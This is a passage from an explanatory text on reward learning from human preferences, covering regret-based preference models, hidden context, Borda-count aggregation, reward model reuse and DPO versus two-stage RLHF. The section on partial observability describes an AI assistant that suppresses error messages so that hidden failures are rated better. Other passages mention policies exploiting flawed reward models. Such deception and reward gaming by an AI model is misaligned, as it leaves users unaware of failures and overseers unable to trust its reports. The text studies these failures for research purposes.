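where V* is the best return still available from a state. Consider again the task that costs 1 point per step, with an agent 5 steps from the goal. Two steps towards the goal give a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away give −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The sums are both −2, so the standard model predicts a 50% chance of preferring either clip. The regret model gives the clip that moves towards the goal a 98% chance.

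To test the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices slightly better than the summed-reward model. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that it typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 57%, against 54% for summed reward. With small sets of preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often. With larger sets, both models did so every time, although some clips had been chosen specifically to help the summed-reward model. These results come from one small game whose rewards the participants already knew. Judging by regret also requires people to recognise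 good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

If people do judge by regret, a standard reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is the negative regret for a single step, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. In the parcel example, entering the corridor and delivering the parcel both have an advantage of 0, and dropping the parcel has an advantage of −10. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when policy optimisation treats these advantages as rewards. If the advantages are exact, the best policies don't change, because no policy can total more than 0 and a policy reaches 0 by taking only best actions. Learning can also be faster, because each step's advantage already takes the future into account.

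Small errors can be much more damaging when the learned advantage is used as a reward. If the best action's learned advantage is 0.1 instead of 0 at every point on a loop, an agent can collect reward by going round the loop forever and may never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead end the episode even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, comparing policies that treated the learned advantage as a reward with policies that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them they had correctly predicted the better method from the sign of the best loop's total. Extending the clips with zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the learned values closer to the right level but did not remove the error.

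Whether the learned score is a reward or an advantage hardly matters for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best answer to that prompt, so the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. The difference matters in longer conversations, where each reply also affects the rest of the conversation. Developers often train each reply to maximise its own score, which makes little sense unless the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes those later effects.

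### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Both models described so far assume that people know what they are comparing. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant didn't try to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

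As an invented example, suppose that leaving the package alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user won't know to fix it. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure, so the run seems worth −3 on average. The Bradley-Terry model gives the run with the hidden error an 88% chance of being preferred to the run with the visible one. The reward model learns that hiding the error is 2 points better, when it is actually 1 point worse. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't correct it, and policy optimisation will favour hiding errors. The visible error would look better only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

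Lang and colleagues prove that even a developer who corrects for this using exact knowledge of evaluators' beliefs may be unable to determine the return from comparisons. Successful installations produce the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely and judges the log to be worth 5, the two kinds of success could be worth 5 and 5, 0 and 10, or 10 and 0. All three possibilities fit the evaluator's choices, but they can lead to different policies, including ones that hide errors, which makes this ambiguity worse than potential shaping.

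In other cases, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs works. Across four settings with a simulated evaluator, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that accounted for those beliefs found it in three. In theory, one of these three should have remained ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck. Real evaluators' beliefs would be much harder to establish, but if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return.

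### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include who is choosing, what instructions they received and what mood they are in.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States, where the Pell Grant helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the students giving feedback are well off. Information about the grant is worth 10 to the other 20% and nothing to the well-off students, while essay tips are worth 1 to everyone. The grant information is worth more on average, 2 against 1, but the essay tips win 80% of the comparisons. If the students gave accurate ratings instead, fitting the average rating would recover the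 2 and the 1. But Casper and colleagues note that, in practice, people use rating scales differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The reward model scores B highest, because B beats the other answers 70% of the time on average and A beats them 60% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

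| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of beating B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Chance of beating C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score 0.41 points higher than B. So the ranking of A and B depends on whether labellers also saw C, which everyone thinks is worse than B. B may well be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer didn't choose this way of combining preferences and may not know about it.

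It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

Comparisons can't reveal the disagreement if they don't include information about who made them. As with the short and long answers earlier, a firm split in opinion can look the same as a slight preference that everyone shares. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that, without further context, choices between pairs can't identify a mixture of reward functions. Modelling annotators individually helps, and Liu, Shi and Sun describe ways to estimate how consistent each one is. The developer must still decide whether to train on the average, on one group's reward or on some other combination.

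Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They applied it to the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two aims without any information about which aim each comparison reflected. Penalising answers with widely spread scores also greatly reduced how often the model preferred answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

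### Keeping more than one possible reward

If the data fit several rewards, a developer can keep all of them instead of choosing one. Bayesian methods give each candidate a probability and update it after every comparison. Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B under one candidate and 1 point worse under another, and both candidates start at 50%. If people choose A twice in a row, the first candidate's probability rises to 73% and then to 88%. The remaining uncertainty can also guide data collection. Liu, Shi and Sun describe rules for this, including asking next about the pair of answers whose reward difference is most uncertain.

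Bayesian updating can't distinguish between two candidate reward functions that predict the same choices. Their relative probabilities stay the same however many comparisons are collected. In the software example, the value assigned to a successful installation with suppressed errors would therefore depend on what the developer assumed at the start.

Robust methods choose the decision with the smallest loss in the worst case, so they don't need these probabilities. Suppose a cautious answer is worth 1 under both candidates, while a bold one is worth 5 under the first and −5 under the second. If the first candidate has a probability of 88%, the bold answer is worth 3.8 on average, and a Bayesian who maximises the average will choose it. A robust method will choose the cautious answer because the bold one could be worth −5.

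Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this approach for several kinds of feedback. They point out that most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data, without estimating how much harm a wrong pick could do. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another and computes the largest possible error in that estimate.

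In an example used to demonstrate Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs. Under the rewards that fit this feedback, the difference in value between the two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice among these rewards could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice would prefer, and a method that returned a single reward would not show this uncertainty.

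The guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the candidates. Rob-ReL treats every comparison of runs as proof that the chosen run's return is at least as high as the other's. Alice could therefore rule out her true reward with a single careless choice, or with one based on regret or an incomplete log.

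## Reasons for learning the reward separately

Any method that learns from comparisons inherits their ambiguities and errors, whether or not it trains a separate reward model, so the case for training one depends on what developers can do with it. Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. For the robot that learned to do backflips, the reward model learned which clips look more like a good backflip, and the policy learned which forces to apply at each joint.

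Proponents claim four advantages for learning the reward separately from the policy. People don't have to judge every interaction. The learner, not the user, works out which actions led to a good outcome. Developers can check the reward separately from the policy. They can also switch to a better learning algorithm when one becomes available.

### Fewer judgements, and only of outcomes

A reward model saves most of the human labour, according to the earlier estimate of labelling hours. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, takes only the prompts from a public dataset of comparisons. The policy generates new answers to them, and a reward model that another group had already released scores each answer.

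This saving doesn't by itself justify a separate reward model. Leike and colleagues were comparing reward modelling with training a policy directly on a person's reaction to each interaction, but DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't need a person to judge every output either. The reward model adds a score for answers that nobody has seen.

Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the credit for a result. Someone watching a game of Go can see who won without knowing which of 200 moves decided it. Reinforcement learning assigns credit over many games, by making moves that occur more often in wins more probable. Leike and colleagues note that, by contrast, learners taught through demonstrations or ratings of single moves rarely become much better than people.

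Credit assignment shifts from people to the learner, but it is still as much work. If a 1,000-token answer gets a low score because of one wrong date, the update makes all 1,000 tokens less probable. The effect concentrates on the date only over many answers, because the other tokens also appear in good answers. People can speed this up by rewarding visible progress, as they did in Enduro. But then they are doing part of the credit assignment again, and a badly chosen reward can change which policy is best unless it is equivalent to potential-based shaping.

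### Whether judging is easier than producing

These advantages depend on the assumptions that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it.

Leike and colleagues support the assumption about judging with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose someone wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns once, and only some pairs of towns have a road between them. There are about 60 million billion possible orders, but checking a proposed route takes only 20 look-ups on a map. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

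Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception. Anyone can answer "yes", but judging whether that is right may mean solving the whole problem. They say judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. That works for the round trip if the answer is yes, because the route is the explanation. If the answer is no, a short explanation may not exist. Nobody knows a general way to write a quickly checkable proof that there is no route, and most computer scientists doubt that such a way exists.

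The claim that a program has no hidden flaw is also hard to check, because it covers every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A reviewer can do better by reasoning about the code, but has to understand somebody else's design, while the programmer could have chosen a design that made the flaw impossible. Writing secure code may therefore sometimes be easier than judging whether code is secure.

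The assumption that outputs are easier to judge than to produce can be true of long proofs and still not help. A proof might take a year to find and a month to check, but a labeller with ten minutes can't check it. If one of its 200 steps is wrong and the labeller has time to check 20 at random, the chance of even looking at the faulty step is 10%. Reward learning needs judgements that are accurate at a price the developer is willing to pay, which is a stronger condition than the one Leike and colleagues state.

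For tasks that are too hard to judge, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, so people can train the assistants with reward modelling too. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. If each of five levels preserved 95% of correct judgements and no errors were corrected, only 77% would remain correct.

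### Checking the reward apart from the policy

Leike and colleagues argue that if judging behaviour is easier than producing it, a reward model should also be easier to interpret and debug than a policy. A developer who trusts the reward model knows what the policy is being trained to do, even if the policy does it badly. But the reward model is also a neural network, sometimes as large as the policy, and nobody can simply read the goal from its weights.

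Developers can test a reward model's scores. Leike and colleagues reproduce plots that compare the learned reward with the real one in nine Atari games. The two matched well in BeamRider, Hero and Q*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. So developers can't safely assume that a model will learn the intended reward "sufficiently" accurately, even when the game displays it.

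Chatbots have no such score to compare with, so researchers build tests with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%. The best reward model averaged 84%, but scored only 66% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

Inspecting a reward model can reveal errors that the policy's performance hides. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models to predict the known rewards of simple grid worlds, then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to infer what the models had learned. One learned rule differed significantly from the real one, yet policies trained on either earned almost identical returns. In a different grid world, the behaviour the learned rule rewarded would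 have earned nothing. This is only a modest precedent for inspecting language models, because the criteria a language model has learned for a helpful answer are much harder to recover than a rule about coloured squares.

A separate reward also makes controlled experiments possible. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the policy, data and optimiser fixed and changed only the judge.

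Developers can also patch a known fault in the reward without collecting new comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts up to 0.5 from the training reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. The penalty rises linearly, so an answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.25 and one at the 8,192-token limit loses the full 0.5. *Rufus-Air* also adds a length penalty to its borrowed reward model. Each patch is itself a hand-written reward, though, and can penalise answers that need to be long.

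Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that a higher score on reward model benchmarks "does not necessarily correlate with superior performance" of the policy trained with that reward model. This is partly because the outcome also depends on the optimiser and the policy's starting point.

### Plugging in a stronger optimiser

With the feedback stored in a reward model, a developer can replace PPO with a better algorithm, or a small policy with a large one, without collecting more feedback. But a better optimiser is also better at finding the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that wrongly earns the top score. An optimiser that tries four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will find the trick 0.4% of the time, while one that tries 1,000 will find it 63% of the time. A stronger optimiser therefore needs a more accurate reward model.

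*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows a policy getting worse with further training. Its reward models are language models that generate a verdict, either directly or after reasoning, and it rates policies on a "gold" Elo scale that stands in for true quality. With a specially trained reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo formula, that 302-point fall means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge had overtaken it, at 542. Such a reversal isn't inevitable. Among judges that answered directly, the specially trained one kept its advantage throughout, and its policy peaked at 961, against 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy.

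Swapping the reward instead of the optimiser has its own cost. As *PoEM* (2026) points out, developers normally have to run reinforcement learning again from scratch whenever the reward model changes. The method in that paper tries to predict the result from policies trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, r̂ = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂, the formula for the optimal policy gives

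π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^w₁ · (π₂(y|x) / π₀(y|x))^w₂,

where π₁ and π₂ are the optimal policies for the old rewards, with the same β and reference policy. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, the optimal policy writes A, B and C 47%, 43% and 10% of the time. For a second reward that gives 1 point to C and nothing to the others, it writes them 13%, 33% and 54% of the time. Multiplying the two policies, dividing by the reference policy and rescaling gives 40%, 37% and 22%, which is the optimum for the sum of the two rewards. The formula is exact only for optimal policies and rewards that combine in this way, but *PoEM* reports that trained policies often come close to such combinations even when the rewards don't.

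### Reusing a reward model with another policy

A reward model that captured people's intentions should be able to train any policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that most earlier work had tested only the policy trained alongside the reward model. In their experiments with small discrete environments and continuous control tasks, some learned rewards failed to train a new policy from scratch. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data. Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Atari when they trained a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model. The agent's score on the reward model rose while its game score collapsed.

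The original policy can succeed with a flawed reward because people correct the reward's errors as training that policy exposes them. A new policy may make different mistakes during training, and nobody has trained the reward model to penalise those.

Reusing a learned reward can also work well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward function and uses feedback to learn a correction to add to it. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, so the result doesn't show that a much stronger optimiser would be safe. For language models, *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites two studies in which reward models trained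 in one language gave useful guidance in another.

Malik and colleagues ran the most direct test for chatbots, training the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 (an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1), averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. They also used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, which leaves the policy unchanged. Four of the 17 reward models show the pattern.

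| Reward model built from | Comparisons used to train it | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but almost useless for PPO, even though its starting point, Llama 3.1 Instruct, descends from the same base model as Tülu 3. The reward model with the lowest score in the table improved the policy by 6 points. Prompts also mattered. The model trained only on Skywork's comparisons, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, did worse than the others built from Tülu 3.

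*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why the best reward model depends on the policy. PPO and similar algorithms learn from differences in score between answers that the policy generates. If those answers all score nearly the same, training barely changes the policy, however well the reward model ranks them. In this invented example, both reward models correctly rank A above B and B above C.

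| | A | B | C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Another reward model | 1 | −0.98 | −1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At first, a policy that writes A and B half the time each, and almost never C, learns 99 times faster from the reward model in the bottom row, while a policy that writes only B and C learns 99 times faster from the one in the top row. Both reward models would get a perfect score on an accuracy benchmark.

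Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's own answers and their mean. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times longer. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, they compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing its rankings. Within six passes through the data, it did worse than reward models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. With four public reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model again depended on the policy. These results concern the speed of learning. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where inaccurate reward models are more likely to misdirect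 the policy. The experiments also used another reward model to stand in for the intended reward.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe for a good reward model rather than the trained model itself. In their experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, while a PPO run took about 768, so training a new reward model to match the policy takes comparatively little compute. But a developer who does this is reusing the set of comparisons, which a developer using DPO could reuse just as well, and this weakens reuse as an argument for a separate reward model.

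### What laboratories do now

Published methods differ in how far they separate learning the reward from optimising the policy. Lambert describes several standard recipes, although the companies behind the most complex models don't release full details. The table shows how preferences or written criteria reach the policy in five published cases.

| Model | Method |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | DPO on about a million comparisons, then checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts |
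| Qwen2.5 (2024) | Reinforcement learning guided by a separate reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Checkable rewards for reasoning, with preference reward models added in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rubrics, with the policy's own network as the judge |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | Another group's open reward model |

Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, and that developers have applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the open OLMo 2 and SmolLM models.

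Written criteria have become common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the laboratories often document them only in part. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing data include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. Unlike a network that outputs a single number, such criteria let people again read part of what the model is trained to do, although how the judge interprets "creativity" is still hidden in a network.

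*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a single network to write and judge answers on tasks that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning improves both abilities together, so this is no longer two-stage RLHF. DeepSeek reports that the judge scores robustly and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because it can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. Judge and policy always share a lineage, which helped in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, but they may also share blind spots. A model that has learned a false claim may write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge. Developers can still save a copy of the network and test its verdicts, but the judge changes every time they train the policy.

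Several laboratories now separate skills instead. They train specialist models for areas such as mathematics or coding, each with its own rewards, and then train one final model to imitate them all. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek-V4 more than ten each. For DeepSeek-V4, the final model minimises

Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ),

where πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. No reward appears in this formula, so the rewards reach the final model only through the specialists. A developer who finds an error in the reward for coding can retrain the coding specialist and leave the others alone, but must then repeat the imitation stage to correct the final model.

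## Training the policy on preferences directly

DPO learns from the same comparisons as two-stage RLHF, under the same assumptions, but doesn't train a separate reward model. If the reward stage were unnecessary, DPO would do at least as well with less work. Comparing the two methods is therefore the most direct test of whether reward learning needs its own stage.

### From two losses to one

Rafailov and colleagues take the earlier formula for the optimal policy, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), and solve it for the reward. Dividing both sides by π₀(y|x), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

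r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

This is the reward for which π would be the optimal policy. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, this leaves

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)).

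The last step is to put this difference into the loss that normally trains the reward model:

L(π) = −E_D[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))].

Only the policy is left to train. A language model can compute the probability of any given answer, so training needs no new samples and no reinforcement learning.

In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy writes A 47% of the time instead of 20%, B 43% instead of 50%, and C 10% instead of 30%. The logarithms of these three ratios are 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14, each lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 1.14. A and B are still 1 point apart, as are B and C, so the predicted choices are the same.

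Training starts with π equal to π₀, where every log-ratio is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each comparison then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by β times the policy's current implied probability that the rejected answer is better. This probability starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and would be 0.88 if it trailed by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

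### The reward that remains

The quantity β log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still models reward, but uses the policy's log-ratio instead of a separate reward model. DPO merges the two networks and the two training stages, but keeps the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy and β. A developer can use a DPO-trained policy to score other models' answers if the reference policy is still available.

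In principle, merging reward learning and policy optimisation loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for every reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. That amount doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every answer some probability and that the trained policy can take any form.

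Because the loss contains only ratios, it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference policy writes the chosen answer 20% of the time and the rejected one 50% of the time, and training changes these to 10% and 5%. The chosen answer's probability has halved, but the rejected answer's has fallen tenfold, so the loss falls. Answers that nobody compared now have 85% of the probability, up from 30%.

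Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, object that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives higher probability to the answers people prefer. Suppose the reference policy produces the rejected answer ten times as often as the chosen one, and the chosen answer's reward is 1 point higher. At β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy still produces the rejected answer 3.7 times as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods have different objectives in such cases, and propose adding explicit constraints to RLHF. In an example this simple, though, exact two-stage training with the same β would reach the same policy. The KL penalty keeps the chosen answer less likely than the rejected one, and either method would make it more likely if β were below 0.43.

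### The first comparisons

DPO performed best in the original experiments. In one of them, GPT-2-large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 training runs with different settings and measured how much reward each method earned for a given KL divergence. DPO earned more than PPO throughout, including when PPO received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward. That version of PPO had no reward errors and pursued the same objective as DPO, so it must have done worse because PPO optimised less well.

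GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. The results showed that DPO was practical, but the comparison varied both the optimiser and the way the data was used.

### Why a reward model shouldn't help

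By 2025 most of the strongest language models still came from two-stage training. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why, starting with an argument against two-stage training. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that processing data can never add information about its source. In two-stage RLHF, the comparisons reach the policy only through the reward model, so the policy can never recover anything the reward model failed to capture. Sampling new answers doesn't help, because a model trained on the same comparisons scores them.

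They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same policy. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The two model classes are equally expressive, so the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that some policy can represent implicitly.
- Every stage finds the exact optimum of its objective.
- The policy network can represent the best DPO policy, which means the best among all conceivable policies.

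Fitting a reward and then computing its optimal policy gives the same policy that DPO would have fitted directly, regardless of how many comparisons there are or what range of answers they cover. This is because maximum likelihood gives the same answer however one labels the candidates. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads 7 times out of 10 can estimate the probability of heads, 0.7, or the log-odds, 0.85, and both describe the same coin.

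Exact optimisation is a stronger assumption than it looks. If each pair appears only once in the data, training can keep lowering a flexible model's loss by widening the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, so there is no finite optimum. In practice, training stops while the loss could still fall, and a reward model and a policy need not stop at equivalent points.

The information-loss argument also sets a limit on how much information the reward model can pass on, but it does not show that passing on less is harmful. Comparisons contain labellers' mistakes as well as their preferences, and the policy is better when the reward model loses information about the mistakes.

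### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theorem by training Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained every policy with DPO's loss to rule out differences between optimisers. One group of policies was trained directly on the human comparisons. For the other group, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy and adding one layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. They call this online DPO, but it counts as two-stage RLHF because it uses a separately trained reward model. Both groups used the same settings and number of training steps.

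Two-stage training led by 10 to 12 points of win rate, although the theorem predicts a tie. Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, here GPT-4o, prefers a method's answer to a baseline answer. The lead stayed roughly the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. Adding a two-stage round to a finished DPO policy also improved it, with no new human data. Bias in GPT-4o's judgments can't explain that improvement, because the extra round also improved the policy on the objective that both methods are supposed to optimise.

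The researchers considered five explanations before proposing their own. One was that feedback on a policy's own answers is inherently more useful, which they rejected because that feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Another was that DPO can't keep the policy near the reference policy unless the data have good coverage. They accepted that this contributes, but both groups had the same kind of penalty, and other studies had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

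The researchers tested whether extra examples make optimisation easier even when they contain no new information. They nearly tripled the number of prompts on which the reward model supplied rankings, but the win rate barely changed.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons came from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which one policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Adding a two-stage round to the DPO policy still helped, but two-stage training from the original starting point, which had been well ahead of DPO, now only matched it. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of summaries. The result suggests that part of the original lead came from training on the policy's own answers, however complex the reward.

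The last of the five is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They picked better summaries from new samples than DPO's implicit reward did. However, they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, even though both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same data. So something made the reward easier to learn in the first place.

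### Are rewards simpler than policies?

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. In their example of a maze, a model learning the reward only has to see that people prefer paths that reach the goal without going through a wall. A model learning the policy from comparisons has to see which direction is better at every junction. This resembles the earlier assumption that judging is easier than producing, but it concerns the number of examples a network needs rather than human effort.

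A language model has junctions too, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a two-word reply is worth 2 if it ends in "thanks" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often, but it follows "Yes" with "thanks" 80% of the time and "No" with "thanks" only 20% of the time. A reward model only has to learn that "thanks" is worth 2. The optimal policy at β = 1 must also begin with "Yes" 73% of the time, because "Yes" is more likely to lead to "thanks". The reward doesn't depend on the first word, but the policy still needs the right probability for each first word, and those probabilities depend on how the reference policy continues from it. Two-stage RLHF can learn them from as many samples as the developer can score, whereas DPO has to learn them from the human comparisons.

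One difficulty for this explanation is that the reward models in the experiments were as large as the policies and could have represented equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks of any size tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. If so, two-stage training would search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

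The explanation can be tested. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. Reward models much smaller than the policy did pick the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones. The advantage of two stages should also disappear when the policy is no more complicated than the reward. With two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, an extra two-stage round raised DPO's win rate by only about 1 point. In another test the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording the new summary reproduces in order. Judging then requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it could copy it. The extra round brought no improvement in this test, even though the policy had not reached a ceiling, since further DPO training still raised the score slightly.

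The results of both tests have other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the human-written summary can hardly predict ROUGE-L, and a bad reward model wouldn't help under any theory. The two-word task used GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones and may have left less room for improvement. Both tests also started from a finished DPO policy, whereas the lead of 10 to 12 points came from runs that started earlier, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. All the experiments used summarisation and one family of fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. They expect two-stage training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, but didn't test this.

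### When one of the models is too weak

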